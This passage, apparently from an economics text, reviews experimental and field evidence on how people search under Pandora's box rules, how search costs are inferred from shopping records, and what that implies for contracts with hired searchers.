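In *Navigation Strategies and Heuristics in Consumer Search*, Moore (2023) gave 100 adults five boxes at a time, each labelled with its lowest and highest possible prize. In a second version, 201 people saw the same choices as graphs of other drivers' ratings for five makes of car.

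| | Numbers | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| First choice had the highest index | 41% | 33% |
| First choice had the highest expected payoff | 32% | 39% |
| Whole search followed Pandora's rule | 23% | 14% |
| Final choice was the same as under the rule | 70% | 62% |
| Earnings compared with the rule | 96% | 95% |

People earned nearly as much as they could have, although they rarely followed the rule throughout. A common error was searching too long: people paid for another investigation 36 per cent of the time when neither the index nor a simpler rule based on expected payoffs justified one. The box with the highest index always had the largest possible prize, so some of the first choices that fitted the index may have come from people who were simply choosing the largest prize.

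In another of Moore's studies, 100 people stated the prize at which they would no longer pay to open a second box. The correct answer is the second box's index. People correctly gave more weight to the box's highest prize than to its lowest, but they were not sensitive enough to costs. When the cost rose by 1, their stated value fell by about 1.1 on average, while the index fell by about 2.4. The index best described the answers of only 28 per cent of people. For half of the 100, the box's expected payoff, with or without the cost subtracted, described their answers better than the index did.

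Evidence on stopping alone is mixed. Schunk and Winter (2005), in *The Relationship Between Risk Attitudes and Heuristics in Search Tasks*, start from earlier findings that simple rules of thumb describe searchers better than the optimal stopping rule for a risk-neutral searcher. Moore describes several such rules, including one in which people consider how much they have already spent, although this should not affect the decision. Marcu and Noussair (2022), in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*, let subjects pay to hold a price while they looked further. Behaviour changed with the costs and the time limit much as it would under optimal search, and adding regret, sunk costs or risk aversion to the model did not improve it. The two findings are compatible, because people can respond to a change in the right direction and still make many individual mistakes.

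### When changing the order is sensible

A searcher who changes the order after a disappointing result is making a mistake only if the payoffs are independent. In *Space Exploration*, Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov (2026) gave subjects a row of 100 positions with hidden prizes of up to 100 cents. In one version, subjects knew that neighbouring prizes differed by at most 10 cents. After a low prize, they moved further along the row than subjects who had no such information. When the limit was 5 cents, they moved further still. A researcher who wrongly assumed independent payoffs would count these sensible moves as mistakes.

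A similar problem affects a test on language models. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses a version of Pandora's box in which exactly one box holds a prize, each check reduces the prize's value, and the model may choose a box without checking it. Even small models could weigh uncertainty against the loss from checking. But the task does not test whether a model would follow Weitzman's rule, because finding one box empty makes the others more likely to hold the prize, and because the model can choose an unchecked box.

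### Turning shopping records into inequalities

Online shops record which products a customer looked at, in what order, and which they bought, but not what the customer expected or how much effort each click took. Researchers who use these records to estimate tastes and search costs therefore usually assume that shoppers follow Pandora's rule.

*An MPEC Estimator for the Sequential Search Model* (2024) sets out the rules for order, stopping and choice on which such estimates rest. Suppose a shopper inspects products 1 to *h* in that order, ignores the rest and buys product *b*. Let u_j be the value of product *j* to her once she has inspected it, u_0 the value of buying nothing, and z_j the product's index. If she followed the rule, then:

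- **Order:** z_1 ≥ z_2 ≥ … ≥ z_h, and z_h is at least as high as the index of every product she ignored.
- **Continuing:** for each product *k* that she inspected, z_k was at least as high as the best of u_0, …, u_(k−1).
- **Stopping:** the best of u_0, …, u_h is at least as high as the index of every product she ignored.
- **Purchase:** u_b is at least as high as u_0 and the value of every other product she inspected.

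The researcher writes the values and indices as functions of things she can see, such as price, plus random terms for personal taste. For any guess about tastes and costs, she can compute the probability that all the inequalities hold. A common method is to choose the guess that makes the recorded searches most likely.

The example shows how to infer a lower bound on a cost from a decision to stop searching. Suppose an outsider knows omega's payoffs but not its cost, c, and sees the department develop alpha, find a saving of 55 and stop. If the department followed the rule, omega's index, 240 − c/0.2, was at most 55, so c must be at least 37.

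In a 2018 study, *The Power of Rankings*, Raluca Ursu applied the model to a field experiment by a large travel website. According to Moore's summary, she found that a hotel's position in the search results affects the cost of inspecting it but not what shoppers expect of it. A hotel near the top of the page therefore has a higher index because it is easier to inspect.

### Why a good fit proves little

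The inequalities assume that the searcher follows the rule, which is what one might want to test. In the example, omega costs 20 and the department stopped too soon. The outsider would instead infer a cost of at least 37, and the model would fit perfectly. Malladi and colleagues point to another way of overestimating costs. Shoppers may stop because the remaining products resemble those they have already seen, but a model with independent payoffs would attribute this to a high search cost.

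The model can fit even more search behavior if beliefs about what an inspection will reveal can also vary. Sato and Shirakawa show that, for projects with two possible payoffs, one way of limiting what inspections reveal makes all the indices equal, so every search order is optimal. The ranges given earlier for alpha's and omega's indices overlap, so either order could be consistent with the rule. Empirical studies usually assume that an inspection reveals everything, and Sato and Shirakawa warn that estimated search costs are highly sensitive to this assumption.

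A model can also predict well when it describes the wrong procedure. Düll, Karle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Search Cost Models*, had online workers look for the lowest price among up to 100 shops, typing a 16-digit code to see each price. The workers could stop after any price, but a model in which shoppers decide in advance how many shops to visit predicted the number of searches and the prices paid about as well as the sequential model.

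Neither model matched the individual records. Subjects often went back to an earlier shop before trying all the others, which they should not do when every shop has the same price distribution and search cost. Search costs that rise, for example through fatigue, could explain some of these returns. Düll and colleagues conclude that both models work well as "as if" descriptions of search, which is enough for forecasting sales but does not show how shoppers decide.

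Evidence from field studies is mixed on whether people search sequentially or decide in advance how many options to check. Düll and colleagues cite a 2012 study by De los Santos and co-authors, in which people shopping for books online returned to earlier shops and were not significantly more likely to continue after seeing a high price. Both patterns suggest that they had fixed the number of shops in advance. Honka and Chintagunta also found support for a fixed number in a 2017 study of car insurance. But in 2016 Bronnenberg and co-authors found that camera buyers tended not to discover the product they chose until late in their search, which fits sequential search better.

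### What this means for hired searchers

The people in these experiments searched for themselves, so the results test the contracts only indirectly. None of the experiments gave subjects a share or debt contract and checked whether their search order changed with the payment. The house sales described at the start involve hired agents, but prices and days on the market can show only when a search ended, not how the agent ranked the prospects. A direct test could use alpha and omega, pay some subjects half of the saving and others 60 per cent, and record which technology they tried first. Subjects who follow the index would try alpha first when paid half and omega first when paid 60 per cent.

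A contractor who looks only one step ahead, as most of the Harvard students seemed to, would not start with omega at any share, because alpha's expected payment minus its cost is always higher. At a share of 60 per cent, this contractor would develop alpha first and try omega only if alpha produced a saving of 55. The company would keep 38.4 on average, compared with 44 if the contractor followed the index.

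Debt contracts are less sensitive to this mistake. With a common debt level of 70, alpha's expected payment just covers its cost and omega's exceeds its cost by 14, so both kinds of contractor start with omega. Separate debt levels of 70 and 140 are more sensitive to it, because both projects just break even and the order depends on the small extra payment that breaks the tie. If that payment is 1 per cent of what the company would otherwise keep, it adds 0.63 to alpha's expected payment and 0.28 to omega's, so the one-step contractor would start with alpha. The company would then keep 70.3 instead of 77.2, which is still more than the 63.4 it would keep with the common debt level and the same extra payment.
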